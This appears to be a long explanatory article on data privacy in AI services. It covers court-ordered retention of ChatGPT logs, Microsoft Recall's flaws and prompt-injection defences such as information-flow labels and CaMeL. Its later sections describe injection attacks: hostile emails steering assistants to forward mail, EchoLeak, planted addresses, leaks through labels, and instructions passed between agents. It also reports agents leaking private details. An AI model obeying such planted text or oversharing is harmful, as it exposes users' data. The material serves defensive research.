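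Artificial text may also reduce the value of private data. Google had a large language model write imitation phone conversations, without using anyone's messages, and used them for the initial training of Gboard's small models. Next-word accuracy was 22.8% higher than when the initial training used ordinary web text. Google still considers private training on real typing critical before it releases these models. But as imitations improve, real text and the protection that makes it usable may add less. Gboard is free, so better typing earns Google money only indirectly, for example if it keeps people on Android phones.

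## ChatGPT's stored conversations: why data that is kept can be demanded

Differential privacy limits what a stranger can extract from a trained model, but it does not protect the conversations in a company's logs. Those logs can leave the company without being stolen, as a lawsuit against OpenAI shows. The New York Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023 for copying its articles to train models, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers asked for records of ChatGPT's answers to users to find out whether it repeats their articles.

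### The order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI normally erases a deleted ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days. The publishers told the court that this destroyed evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". If the woman with the hepatitis C result had asked ChatGPT about it that June and deleted the chat the same evening, OpenAI would have had to keep the chat.

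OpenAI (2025) objected on 3 June that the order disregarded the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's public statement *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists those the order affected: users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most business customers who send prompts from their own software.

On 27 May the judge confirmed that large organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise were exempt from the preservation order. OpenAI had argued that it did not have "possession, custody, or control" of their logs, and each organisation's administrators decide how long to keep them. OpenAI also lists ChatGPT Edu, whose administrators have the same control, as exempt. Chats from both products still exist, so the exemption depends on a legal view of whose data they are. Business customers with a zero-retention agreement were unaffected for a technical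 reason, because OpenAI does not store their prompts or answers and so had nothing to preserve.

The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In an update that October, OpenAI wrote that it still held some data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could open. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

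In a motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) allege that OpenAI disobeyed the order by continuing to delete chats, including more than a million that they had selected as evidence. OpenAI answered that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). If the publishers are right, OpenAI deleted some users' chats even though it had publicly said it could not, and users had no way to check.

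### Twenty million conversations

In May 2025, the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers asked the court for 120 million before accepting OpenAI's figure. In August, the publishers chose the conversations from a list of dates and similar details, and OpenAI began to retrieve them and remove identifying information. In October, the two sides disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample or only search it.

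In a court filing of 10 December, OpenAI (2025) argued for using software to find conversations that share runs of words with the publishers' articles, and handing over only those. For the rest, automatic labels would show what people use ChatGPT for. The publishers had earlier estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their articles, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI also cited a 2010 appeal ruling that a lower court should not have ordered the release of thousands of wiretapped conversations without limiting it to the relevant ones. It also pointed out that the Times had so far successfully refused to hand over its staff's chats with OpenAI's models.

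In a letter to the judge, the publishers called OpenAI's stated concern for privacy "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025). In a later motion, they added that OpenAI had already removed the identities from another 78 million conversations by June 2023 for its own tests.

Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million logs in November and refused to reconsider in December. She found that even conversations without any copied text were relevant, because OpenAI's defence relies partly on the many other things people do with ChatGPT. She considered users sufficiently protected because identities are removed, a court order restricts who may see the evidence, and the number of logs was reduced from tens of billions to 20 million.

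District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he also rejected the privacy objection. He said the wiretap case was different because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI keeps them "in the normal course of its business". On that reasoning, a company that routinely keeps conversations weakens its users' claim to privacy in court.

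### How OpenAI removed identities

OpenAI's usual software removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. OpenAI told the court that the software is not designed to remove private details that do not identify anyone by themselves, such as a diagnosis, a person's finances or confidential computer code.

Before delivering the sample on 15 December 2025, OpenAI ran an additional AI tool that made over 19 billion redactions, which the judge put at more than a thousand per conversation. She called the result "unusable". Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*, report that she told OpenAI to redo the work quickly and redact less. OpenAI delivered a new version on 22 January. The publishers complain that it still hides the names of their websites, which they need to search for.

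Fewer redactions make the conversations more useful as evidence but probably reveal more private details. The main protection is now access control. OpenAI says in its running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, that its controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing anything not directly relevant.

### Where the dispute stands

The demands have grown since then. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Judge Wang ordered OpenAI in March to produce 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter against repeating protected text. These apparently include the 78 million OpenAI had prepared for its own tests, which would mean that even an internal copy made for a good purpose can be demanded.

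On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding important evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat as established that the full logs would have shown substantial copying.

OpenAI asked on 4 September for a ruling without a trial. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI states that its expert found 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' text in the 20 million conversations, and that the publishers' experts found even lower rates. That is very few copies for so large a disclosure, although the count excludes close paraphrases. The publishers also argue that OpenAI's deletions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up their websites. According to Rijo (2026),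 in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, they were still waiting for a decision on 2 November.

### What a court cannot obtain

A company cannot hand over data it never stored, which protected the zero-retention customers. Stateless servers give the same protection to everyone who uses them. If a company stores data that only its users can decrypt, it can hand over the encrypted file, but a court could not read it.

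Still, the May 2025 order applied to future chats. It required OpenAI to stop deleting them, which a company can do by changing a setting. A sealed server with no function for saving requests would need new software to do so, and phones that check a public log would not send requests to a server running that software until the company had listed it there. The case did not settle whether a court could order a company to write and publish such software.

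Most services rely on weaker forms of data minimisation, which leave different things exposed.

Short retention limits how far back an intruder or a court can reach. On ChatGPT's consumer versions, the 30-day retention period starts only when the user deletes a chat, so OpenAI keeps any chat the user never deletes. Recent data is also the easiest to search. According to the publishers' motion, OpenAI keeps logs in a searchable form for 30 days before it deletes or compresses them.

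Zero-retention contracts remove the log, but the text is still readable in server memory while the model processes it. The customer also has to trust the provider not to store prompts, and some providers that Dragos tested with bait had stored them anyway. OpenAI offers these contracts to business customers, not to ordinary ChatGPT users.

Temporary chats do not appear in the user's history, so someone else who picks up the phone won't see them there, but the company may still hold the text. OpenAI keeps a temporary chat for up to 30 days, and the 2025 order covered these chats too. Meta's Incognito Chat offers more protection because it runs on sealed servers.

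Software on the woman's phone could keep her name and her doctor's out of the company's logs by replacing them with placeholders before sending the prompt, then putting the names back into the answer. But such software makes mistakes, as Presidio did in Furukawa and Oprea's experiment. The diagnosis also has to stay in the prompt, because the assistant cannot answer a question about it otherwise.

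**Separating identity from content** means storing chats under random numbers and keeping the list that links those numbers to accounts elsewhere, under stricter access control. A thief who copies only the chats gets no account names. But the company can still use the list to match chats to accounts, and a court can ask for both the chats and the list. Apple's anonymous tokens protect users better because they are meant to keep Apple from learning who sent a request.

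### Why a conversation without names can still identify someone

Suppose the woman writes that she teaches music at a secondary school, has twin daughters and has just tested positive for hepatitis C. Software removes her name, her town and the school, but leaves the county, which has half a million inhabitants. Perhaps 35 women teach music in secondary schools there, and probably no more than one of them has twin daughters. Any parent at the school could identify her and learn her diagnosis.

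None of these details identifies her on its own, so a program that looks for names and numbers would not remove them. Removing every job, illness and family detail would protect her better, but few of the conversations would still make sense.

In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her queries. OpenAI used this example against the Times in court.

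*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on the case, argues that the danger grows with the number of chats because readers can connect details across them. This risk is serious when someone has a person's whole history, as with AOL, but smaller in the OpenAI sample. If the sample contains one in every thousand conversations, it would include an average of 0.5 conversations per person among people who have had 500. Even so, a single long conversation can contain as much about a person as the music teacher's did.

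### Learning from chats that nobody reads

Companies also keep conversations to learn what people use an assistant for and where it fails. Anthropic's Clio, which the company introduced in December 2024, does this without having staff read the chats:

1. The model Claude summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings.
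3. Clio discards any group that has too few conversations or comes from too few different accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without personal details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any that might identify someone. Staff then browse what is left, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

The woman's question might end up in a group called "living with a chronic infection". The threshold applies to the number of accounts as well as conversations, because otherwise one person who asked the same rare question fifty times could meet it alone.

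Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. To test privacy, Anthropic had Claude look for private details at each stage, and it found almost none in the final descriptions. The privacy test is weaker evidence, because a model that fails to recognise a detail as private when writing a summary may also miss it when checking one. The threshold also doesn't mathematically guarantee privacy, because someone with many accounts could write conversations that resemble the woman's and push a group about her over the threshold.

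In 2025 Google researchers proposed a successor, Urania, that adds differential privacy. It adds noise when grouping conversations, picks out keywords that many of them share, and has a model describe each group from those keywords alone. This limits how much any one conversation can affect the result, but the descriptions lose detail. OpenAI used a simpler method for a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT. It removed the identities from a million messages, and it told the court that none of the researchers was allowed to see the contents.

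All these methods start from readable conversations. They limit what a curious employee sees, but a court can still demand the originals as long as the company keeps them. A company could reduce that exposure by analyzing each conversation soon after it ends and then deleting the text.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes data minimisation a legal duty. Under Article 5, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. A company may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires, and must be able to show that it follows these rules. The largest fine for breaking them is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

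Article 25 requires a company to build data protection into a system, both when designing it and while running it. The default settings must limit how much data the system collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps the data and who can access it. A company whose chatbot stores every conversation until the user objects therefore has to justify that default.

The duty is flexible, however. Article 25 lets a company consider cost, risk and the available technology, and neither article sets a number of days. What is "necessary" also depends on the purpose, so a company that names a broad one, such as improving its services, can argue for keeping more. The GDPR still applies to chats stored under random numbers if the company can link them to people. The right to have data erased does not apply when someone needs the data for a legal claim, so European law would not have protected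 every deleted chat from a lawsuit.

### The case for keeping logs

Stored conversations help a company detect abuse and investigate failures. Some abuse is visible only over time, because a person preparing a cyberattack may ask a series of questions that each look harmless. If an assistant gives dangerous medical advice, an engineer may need the original request to find out why. The publishers' lawsuit shows that logs can also be evidence against the company itself. If OpenAI had never kept any conversations, the publishers would have found it much harder to establish how often ChatGPT repeats their articles to real users. A company could delete incriminating conversations and claim it did so to protect privacy.

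Detecting abuse and tracing faults are good reasons to keep some data for a limited time. Software can check for abuse while it handles a request and save only the suspicious conversations. It can also record the type of fault without the conversation's text, and ask the user for permission to send the conversation when an engineer needs it. Apple runs its AI servers without general-purpose logs, though this makes faults harder for its engineers to trace.

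Automatic checks will miss kinds of abuse that nobody has thought of, so a company may reasonably want to keep the last several weeks of chats to search when it discovers a new kind. That does not justify keeping everyone's chats for years. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, made a similar point about OpenAI's privacy defence in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*: "You don’t retain the data for longer than you need it for."

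### What stored chats cost and earn

OpenAI told the court that it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on handing over evidence, according to MLex. Those figures cover more than chat logs, and the company has an interest in making the burden sound heavy. OpenAI may also have lost customers because of the order. Willison (2025), a software developer, called it a "massive competitive disadvantage", because businesses could switch to providers that were still free to delete their data. This was a prediction made within weeks of the order, and OpenAI's zero-retention customers did not have this reason to leave.

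Advertising gives a company a new reason to keep chats. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States. The company can select ads based on the topic of the current conversation and, if the user allows it, on past chats. OpenAI says advertisers cannot see the conversations and that it does not show ads next to sensitive subjects such as health. Meta also uses conversations with its assistant to select ads.

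The company can choose some advertisements using only the current conversation. If someone asks about running shoes, it can show an advertisement for them and delete the chat afterwards. To show that person the same advertisement a month later, while they are asking for a recipe, it has to keep the chat or a profile made from it. Personalised advertising therefore makes old conversations a source of income, and the company loses a little of that income with each deletion.

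## Microsoft's Recall and Copilot: deciding who and what may read the data

For Microsoft's Recall and Copilot, who and what can read personal data matters more than where it is stored. A court cannot obtain data from a software company if the data never leaves the person's own computer, but other people and programs may still be able to read it. Microsoft ran into this problem with Recall, a Windows feature that takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so that people can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft's assistant Copilot poses a related problem because it reads a person's mail and files with all of that person's access rights, and strangers can write some of what it reads.

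### Recall's first design

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of computers that can run AI models locally. Software on the PC extracts the text from each snapshot of the screen and saves it in a searchable database. None of this data has to leave the PC, and Microsoft told reporters that a hacker could not steal Recall data remotely.

*Privacy of Windows Copilot+ Recall*, a blog post, quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who tried the preview. He reported that Recall's database was a plain-text record in the user's own folder, which a program could read without administrator rights. Willison (2024) describes a test in which Beaumont ran an infostealer, a common kind of malware that copies passwords and files. Microsoft's security software detected it, but too late to protect the data.

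Suppose the woman with the hepatitis C result had read the clinic's message on such a PC. The end-to-end encryption in her messaging app would not have kept the message out of the snapshot, because the screen shows decrypted text. Deleting the message would not have deleted the snapshot. A thief who had the database could have searched it for the names of diseases.

Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool called TotalRecall that extracted the data. Microsoft then withdrew Recall from the June launch of the PCs. The company promised extra security in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* and moved the preview to Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows.

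### What the redesign changed and what it missed

The rebuilt Recall stays off until the user turns it on, and it opens only after the user signs in with Windows Hello, which recognises a face or fingerprint. Recall encrypts the snapshots with keys that a security chip in the PC protects. It handles them inside an enclave, an area of memory closed to the rest of Windows, much like the sealed memory on WhatsApp's servers. According to SecurityWeek, nothing is supposed to leave the enclave unless the user asks for it.

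Microsoft also added a filter meant to stop Recall from saving card numbers, passwords and similar details. The Tom's Hardware article *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* describes an early test of the rebuilt preview. The filter worked on two shopping sites but missed much else. Recall saved a card number typed into Notepad, even though the words "Capital One Visa" were next to it.

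The Register's *Tested* (2025) showed that Recall's filter still had gaps after the general release. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers* reports that the filter caught some passwords and most Social Security numbers, and kept the tester's bank account number out of the database. But Recall saved screens that showed his balance and deposits. A filter built to spot numbers and passwords would probably also miss a clinic's message about a blood test.

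The sign-in is weaker than it sounds, because it accepts a PIN in place of a face or fingerprint. TweakTown's *Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting sensitive data like credit cards and passwords* points out that anyone who knows the PIN can open the snapshots. A partner who knew the woman's PIN could look through what she had read without using malware.

In 2026, Hagenah released TotalRecall Reloaded, which extracts Recall data without attacking the encryption or the enclave. The tool waits until the user signs in to Recall, then copies the data after it leaves the enclave for display, according to Neowin's *Windows 11's controversial Recall is under fire again, while Microsoft denies flaws*. The tool can also obtain the latest snapshot without a sign-in. "The vault is real, but the trust boundary ends too early," Hagenah says in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over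 Windows Recall again*. Microsoft answered that this was "not a bypass", according to a timeline by the blogger Vivian Voss.

Microsoft has a point, because a program on Windows generally has the rights of the person who runs it, and malware with those rights could take its own screenshots. But without Recall, the malware would have to be on the PC while the woman was reading the clinic's message, whereas with Recall, malware that arrives months later may still find it.

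Signal, an encrypted messaging app, decided not to rely on the redesign. In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (2025), Signal developer Joshua Lund announced a setting, on by default in Windows 11, that keeps Recall from capturing chats. SecurityWeek's *Signal Adds Screenshot-Blocker to Thwart 'Windows Recall'* reports that any capture of the chat window comes out blank. The setting uses the same technology that stops people from taking screenshots of Netflix films. The Hans India's *Signal Blocks Recall to Protect Chats on Windows 11* notes that it may also interfere with screen readers, which read text aloud to blind people, so users can turn it off. Windows Central's *Microsoft has simply given us no other option* takes its title from Signal's complaint. The block also protects people who do not use Recall. The woman's sister cannot see whether Recall is running on the woman's PC, and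 if it were, its database would include the sister's messages too without the block.

### Why permissions fail when an assistant reads strangers' text

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, can search an employee's mail and files and act on what it finds. It has the same access permissions as the employee. Those permissions work for a program that does only what its user wants, but a language model receives the user's request and the text it reads as a single stream. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow the instructions in one part of that stream and ignore those in another.

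In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers give an example of prompt injection. An employee asks an assistant to summarise the emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email, from an attacker, tells the assistant to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The permission system checks whether the employee may read that message and send mail, but not who wanted the message sent. The employee is allowed to do both, so the message goes out.

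EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later read that email while answering an unrelated question, it could leak information from the employee's other mail and files without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

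Companies also train models to ignore planted instructions and add filters to detect them. These measures stop many attacks, but attackers can keep trying until something works. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 100% of attacks defeated a combination of two such defences, and twelve others were broken with similar ease.

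### Fewer rights, or more questions

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the rights its task requires. An assistant that can read mail but not send it cannot forward anything to an attacker. But the employee wanted the summary sent to a manager, so the assistant needs both rights. Fixed lists of permitted websites have a similar weakness, as Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Flowsh*. Opening a public web page is usually harmless, but the address an agent requests can contain confidential data.

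Telling a model to use as little data as possible protects the data less than removing the model's access rights. *GapLeak* (2026) reports that agents that lack information tend to look for it in sources they are not supposed to use, and that a manipulative website can then get them to disclose what they found. Least-privilege instructions only partly reduced this, and agents given them completed fewer tasks.

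A company can also require the agent to get the user's permission before it does anything consequential. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high rate does not necessarily indicate carelessness. But Anthropic also found that users pay less attention as they receive more requests. And a request to run a command often does not show what the command will do, so even a careful user may approve one that leaks data.

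### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to each piece of data, and software checks the labels before the agent acts. Costa and colleagues use two kinds:

- **Integrity** records whether data is trusted or untrusted. An email from outside is untrusted, because anyone could have written it. Whatever the agent derives from a mixture of trusted and untrusted data is also untrusted.
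- **Confidentiality** records who may read the data. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read document *x*, and the agent writes a summary *z* of documents *x* and *y*, then *R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*). If Ana, Ben and Carla may read the first document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the second, only Ben and Carla may read the summary.

The agent may send data to someone only if that person is already permitted to read it or if the decision to send it rests only on trusted data. The second condition lets an employee deliberately send a confidential file to a client. In the project email example, the agent may not send the top message to the attacker, because the attacker is not permitted to read it and the decision to send it came from an untrusted email.

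This method on its own would make an assistant nearly useless, because after the agent reads one email from outside, everything it decides is untrusted and it can no longer send most things without asking. CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions.

### CaMeL on one request

Suppose an employee tells the agent: "Send the minutes to the person named in this document." CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A *planner* sees the request but neither file, and writes a short program. This one is adapted from a similar example in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026):

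```
document = open_file("this document")
address = ask_reader("Find the email address of the person named here", document)
minutes = open_file("minutes")
send_email(to=address, attachment=minutes)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the program line by line:

1. It opens the document and labels it untrusted, because an outsider may have written it.
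2. It gives the document to the second model, the *reader*. The reader cannot send mail or open files, and its answer has to be an email address. The address inherits the untrusted label.
3. It opens the minutes and labels them with their permitted readers, for example the members of a committee.
4. Before it sends anything, it checks the labels. The address is untrusted, so the minutes can go out automatically only if their label lists that person as a reader. Otherwise, the interpreter asks the employee.

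If the document contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox, that instruction may mislead the reader, but the reader has no tools, and the instruction never reaches the planner. The program was complete before the document was opened, and none of its steps touches the inbox.

The attacker does better by planting a false address. Separating the two models does not prevent this, because the program already includes a step that sends the minutes to whatever address the reading model finds. The label check does help, because the attacker is not permitted to read the minutes. The employee then sees a question about the unfamiliar address, and the protection depends on the employee noticing that it is wrong. A real new client's address raises the same kind of question, so some legitimate requests also need approval.

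Willison points out that this separation could also protect privacy. Only the reader needs access to the files, and its task is simple enough that a small model on the user's own device might do it. The company running the planner in the cloud would then see the request but not the document or the minutes.

### How well it works and what it costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging app Slack, with attacks planted in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks while completing about as many tasks as other agents. In later tests, CaMeL still stopped the attacks but completed far fewer tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own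 system. The researchers had adapted CaMeL to fit their test, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, looked for the source of the cost. They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with the label checks on and off, and compared it with Randori, an agent of their own:

| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
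| CaMeL, label checks off | 67–71% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, label checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Randori, label checks always on | 65–75% | 2 of 1,296 |

With so few tasks, each percentage could be off by 20 points or more. Still, the table suggests that separating the planner from the reader provides most of the protection in this test, and that the label checks cause most of the downside. About two-thirds of the attacks needed a step that the plan for the user's task would never contain. The label checks matter for the rest, such as attacks that put a false account number into a payment the user wanted.

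Many of the tasks CaMeL failed resemble the request about the minutes. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the account number comes from a file that an attacker could have changed. In real use, the agent could ask the user, but the benchmark has no user to ask, so the task counts as failed. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this made earlier comparisons unfair, because agents without label checks also need supervision in practice, yet researchers had scored them as if a person approved everything they did.

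They suggest it is fairer to compare agents by how much they can do before they need a person. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that has to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without help, while FIDES, the label-tracking agent from Costa and colleagues, completed 50.1%. Prudentia, a new version whose planner is given the label rules and tries to work within them, completed 59.1%. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can confirm the email once instead of answering ten questions.

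Kim and colleagues extended labels to the command line, where programmers' agents do much of their work. On a programming benchmark, their system needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task than a loosely restricted agent that asks for approval whenever an action might be unsafe, but its completion rate was 9.7 percentage points lower. On 17 office tasks, it needed 5.8 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 7.9 points lower. All three systems come largely from Microsoft researchers, who tested them on benchmarks and not in Copilot.

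### Gaps that researchers found in 2026

Garby and colleagues found that secrets could leak despite CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program changes a public note only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the note keeps its public label. But anyone who sees the unchanged note knows that the balance is high. They also found that CaMeL restarts a failed program from outside the part that tracks labels, and an attacker could use repeated restarts to leak a secret bit by bit.

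They built Randori on a small programming language and gave computer-checked proofs that the language cannot lose labels in this way. Randori's planner can still approve untrusted data in advance when the task seems to require it. This helps it complete more tasks, but it also explains the two successful attacks. In both, the user asked the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and the attacker had rewritten the file. With advance approval turned off, the same attack failed, but so did some legitimate tasks.

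*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's guarantee also fails when agents give each other work. The researchers asked three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applications. One agent fetched the applications, which contained a planted instruction, and another passed the summary to a third for sending. The third agent treated everything it received as a request from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers had left out the label checks, which might have caught the email, but only if the labels had survived the handover.

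The proposed solution passes instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent used it alone, and never with the new method. Agents completed fewer tasks with the new method, though the drop was smaller for stronger models.

Agents that operate a screen by clicking are harder to protect because the planner cannot reliably predict what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues had the planner write alternative steps for everything it predicted might appear, such as a cookie notice. This preserved up to 57% of the performance of leading models. A deceptive web page could still mislead the agent into following the wrong alternative. Labels help little because a click has no fixed meaning.

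CaMeL checks each step just before running it, so it may do a lot of work before reaching a forbidden last step. Nikolaou and colleagues reduced this waste with an extension that examines the whole program first. The extension could detect from the program's text that the address for the minutes comes from an untrusted document and, before any work begins, have the planner add a request for approval.

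### Do agents use only what they need?

An agent can also leak personal data without an attacker, by including details the task doesn't require. AgentDAM, a test from Meta researchers, measures how often this happens (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025). Its 246 tasks use working copies of Reddit, a shopping site and the code-sharing site GitLab. For each task, the agent receives a private chat, email or note that contains both the information it needs and sensitive details it doesn't. In one example, two friends discuss how to live with a cat allergy, and the agent has to write a Reddit post about it without mentioning an employer or a home address.

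The researchers ran each agent with its normal instructions, then with added instructions that explained what counts as sensitive and gave examples of how to leave it out:

| Model | Leaked data: normal → added instructions | Completed task: normal → added instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% → 8.5% | 45.5% → 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% → 17.9% | 34.1% → 32.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% → 10.6% | 48.0% → 42.3% |
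| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% → 7.7% | 33.3% → 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% → 6.1% | 40.2% → 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% → 6.5% | 35.0% → 30.9% |

These models are now old, so their leak rates are a poor guide to those of current models. They also completed fewer than half the tasks, and an agent that stops before it posts anything leaks nothing. More capable agents could therefore leak more often if they were no more careful. Most leaks occurred when the agent had to write a longer text, especially a Reddit post.

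Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models directly whether it was acceptable to share each sensitive detail, and concluded that the answers make models look more discreet than they are. But their comparison seems to use task-completion rates instead of privacy scores. With the privacy scores, the conclusion holds for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o gave the discreet answer 91.5% of the time but acted discreetly only 63.8% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo did about as well in both tests, and the two Llama models were more discreet in their actions than in their answers.

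Labels would not easily prevent these leaks. If the whole chat about the cat allergy has one private label, any post based on it is also private, and the agent cannot publish it without the user's approval. But a post the user approves can still include the home address. To block only the address, the software would have to label each detail separately and recognise which ones are sensitive, which is also difficult for Recall's filter.

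### What Recall's first design cost Microsoft

Microsoft released Recall generally eleven months after announcing it. According to Voss, it withdrew the feature in June 2024, missed a planned release in October, gave Windows Insiders the rebuilt version in November and released it to all Copilot+ PCs in April 2025. Most people who bought one of these PCs in the meantime did not get a feature that Microsoft had announced with them. Only part of the delay was due to the first design, because the encryption and the enclave would have taken time to build even if Microsoft had planned them from the start.

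The damage to Microsoft's reputation is harder to measure. Engadget's *Microsoft explains how it's tackling security and privacy for Recall* calls the launch "botched" and the condemnation "swift and damning". Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database*, considers the rebuilt version a big improvement but still a privacy risk. In 2026, an editor at the technology site TechSpot suspected that few people "in their right mind" would turn Recall on. These are journalists' opinions, and no published sales or usage figures show whether customers agreed. Signal's decision to block Recall is firmer evidence of lost trust. Signal introduced the block a month after the rebuilt version's general release, knowing it might make the app harder for blind people to use.

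## The economic argument that protection repays the platform owner

Microsoft's delay in adding protection to Recall hurt the company. It is harder to say whether a platform owner gains by building protection early, because the costs start immediately and most of the returns depend on what users, courts and competitors do years later.

### Where a return could come from

Users may share more if they know how the company will use their data. *Online Privacy and Information Disclosure by Consumers* (Ichihashi, 2020) models a seller that can use what it learns about a shopper's tastes to recommend products and set prices. The seller earns more if it commits not to use this information to set prices, because the shopper then reveals more. But the commitment leaves the shopper worse off, so a protection that repays the company does not necessarily benefit the user.

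Protection may also let the owner offer AI features that rely on data it could not otherwise use, as Meta did with WhatsApp messages. Respondents to a survey in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) would generally let a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its answers, but not their email, their search history or the data on their devices. An assistant that summarises a day's messages needs the kind of data they refused. Some of them might agree if the company could not read the data, and the same could be true of health records.

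Users may stay longer on a platform that protects their data. *Privacy Protection, Security, and Consumer Retention*, by Jullien, Lefouili and Riordan, models a website that sells third parties access to its users. Some third parties are a nuisance or malicious, and users who have a bad experience may leave. The website therefore has a reason to sell less access or to spend money on screening buyers.

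Breaches and lawsuits cost less when there is little data to steal or demand. Protection can also win business customers, who can insist on audits and contracts. In a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants, employers or schools provided 72% of the paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot, but only 21% of those for ChatGPT (Zou, 2026, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*). Regulators may also be easier to satisfy, since a company that cannot read its users' data has less to justify under the GDPR.

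### What the owner pays and gives up

Protecting personal data, as Apple does with Private Cloud Compute, requires spending on servers and engineers and slows updates. The owner also gives up income from training on chats and using them to choose advertisements.

The income a platform loses when personal data is protected can exceed what the data is worth to those who use it. Liu, Lu and Wang (2026), in *The Source of Data Value*, explain why with a model of a marketplace that sells customer data to its sellers. Suppose, using invented figures, that two sellers each earn $100 without the data. If both buy it, they undercut each other with personalized offers and earn $95 each. If only one buys it, the other earns $80. Each seller will therefore pay up to $15 for data that leaves them both poorer. The marketplace loses this income if shoppers can withhold their data and still buy. In the model,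 shoppers reveal nothing to a seller who has sole access, so the other seller loses nothing by refusing to pay.

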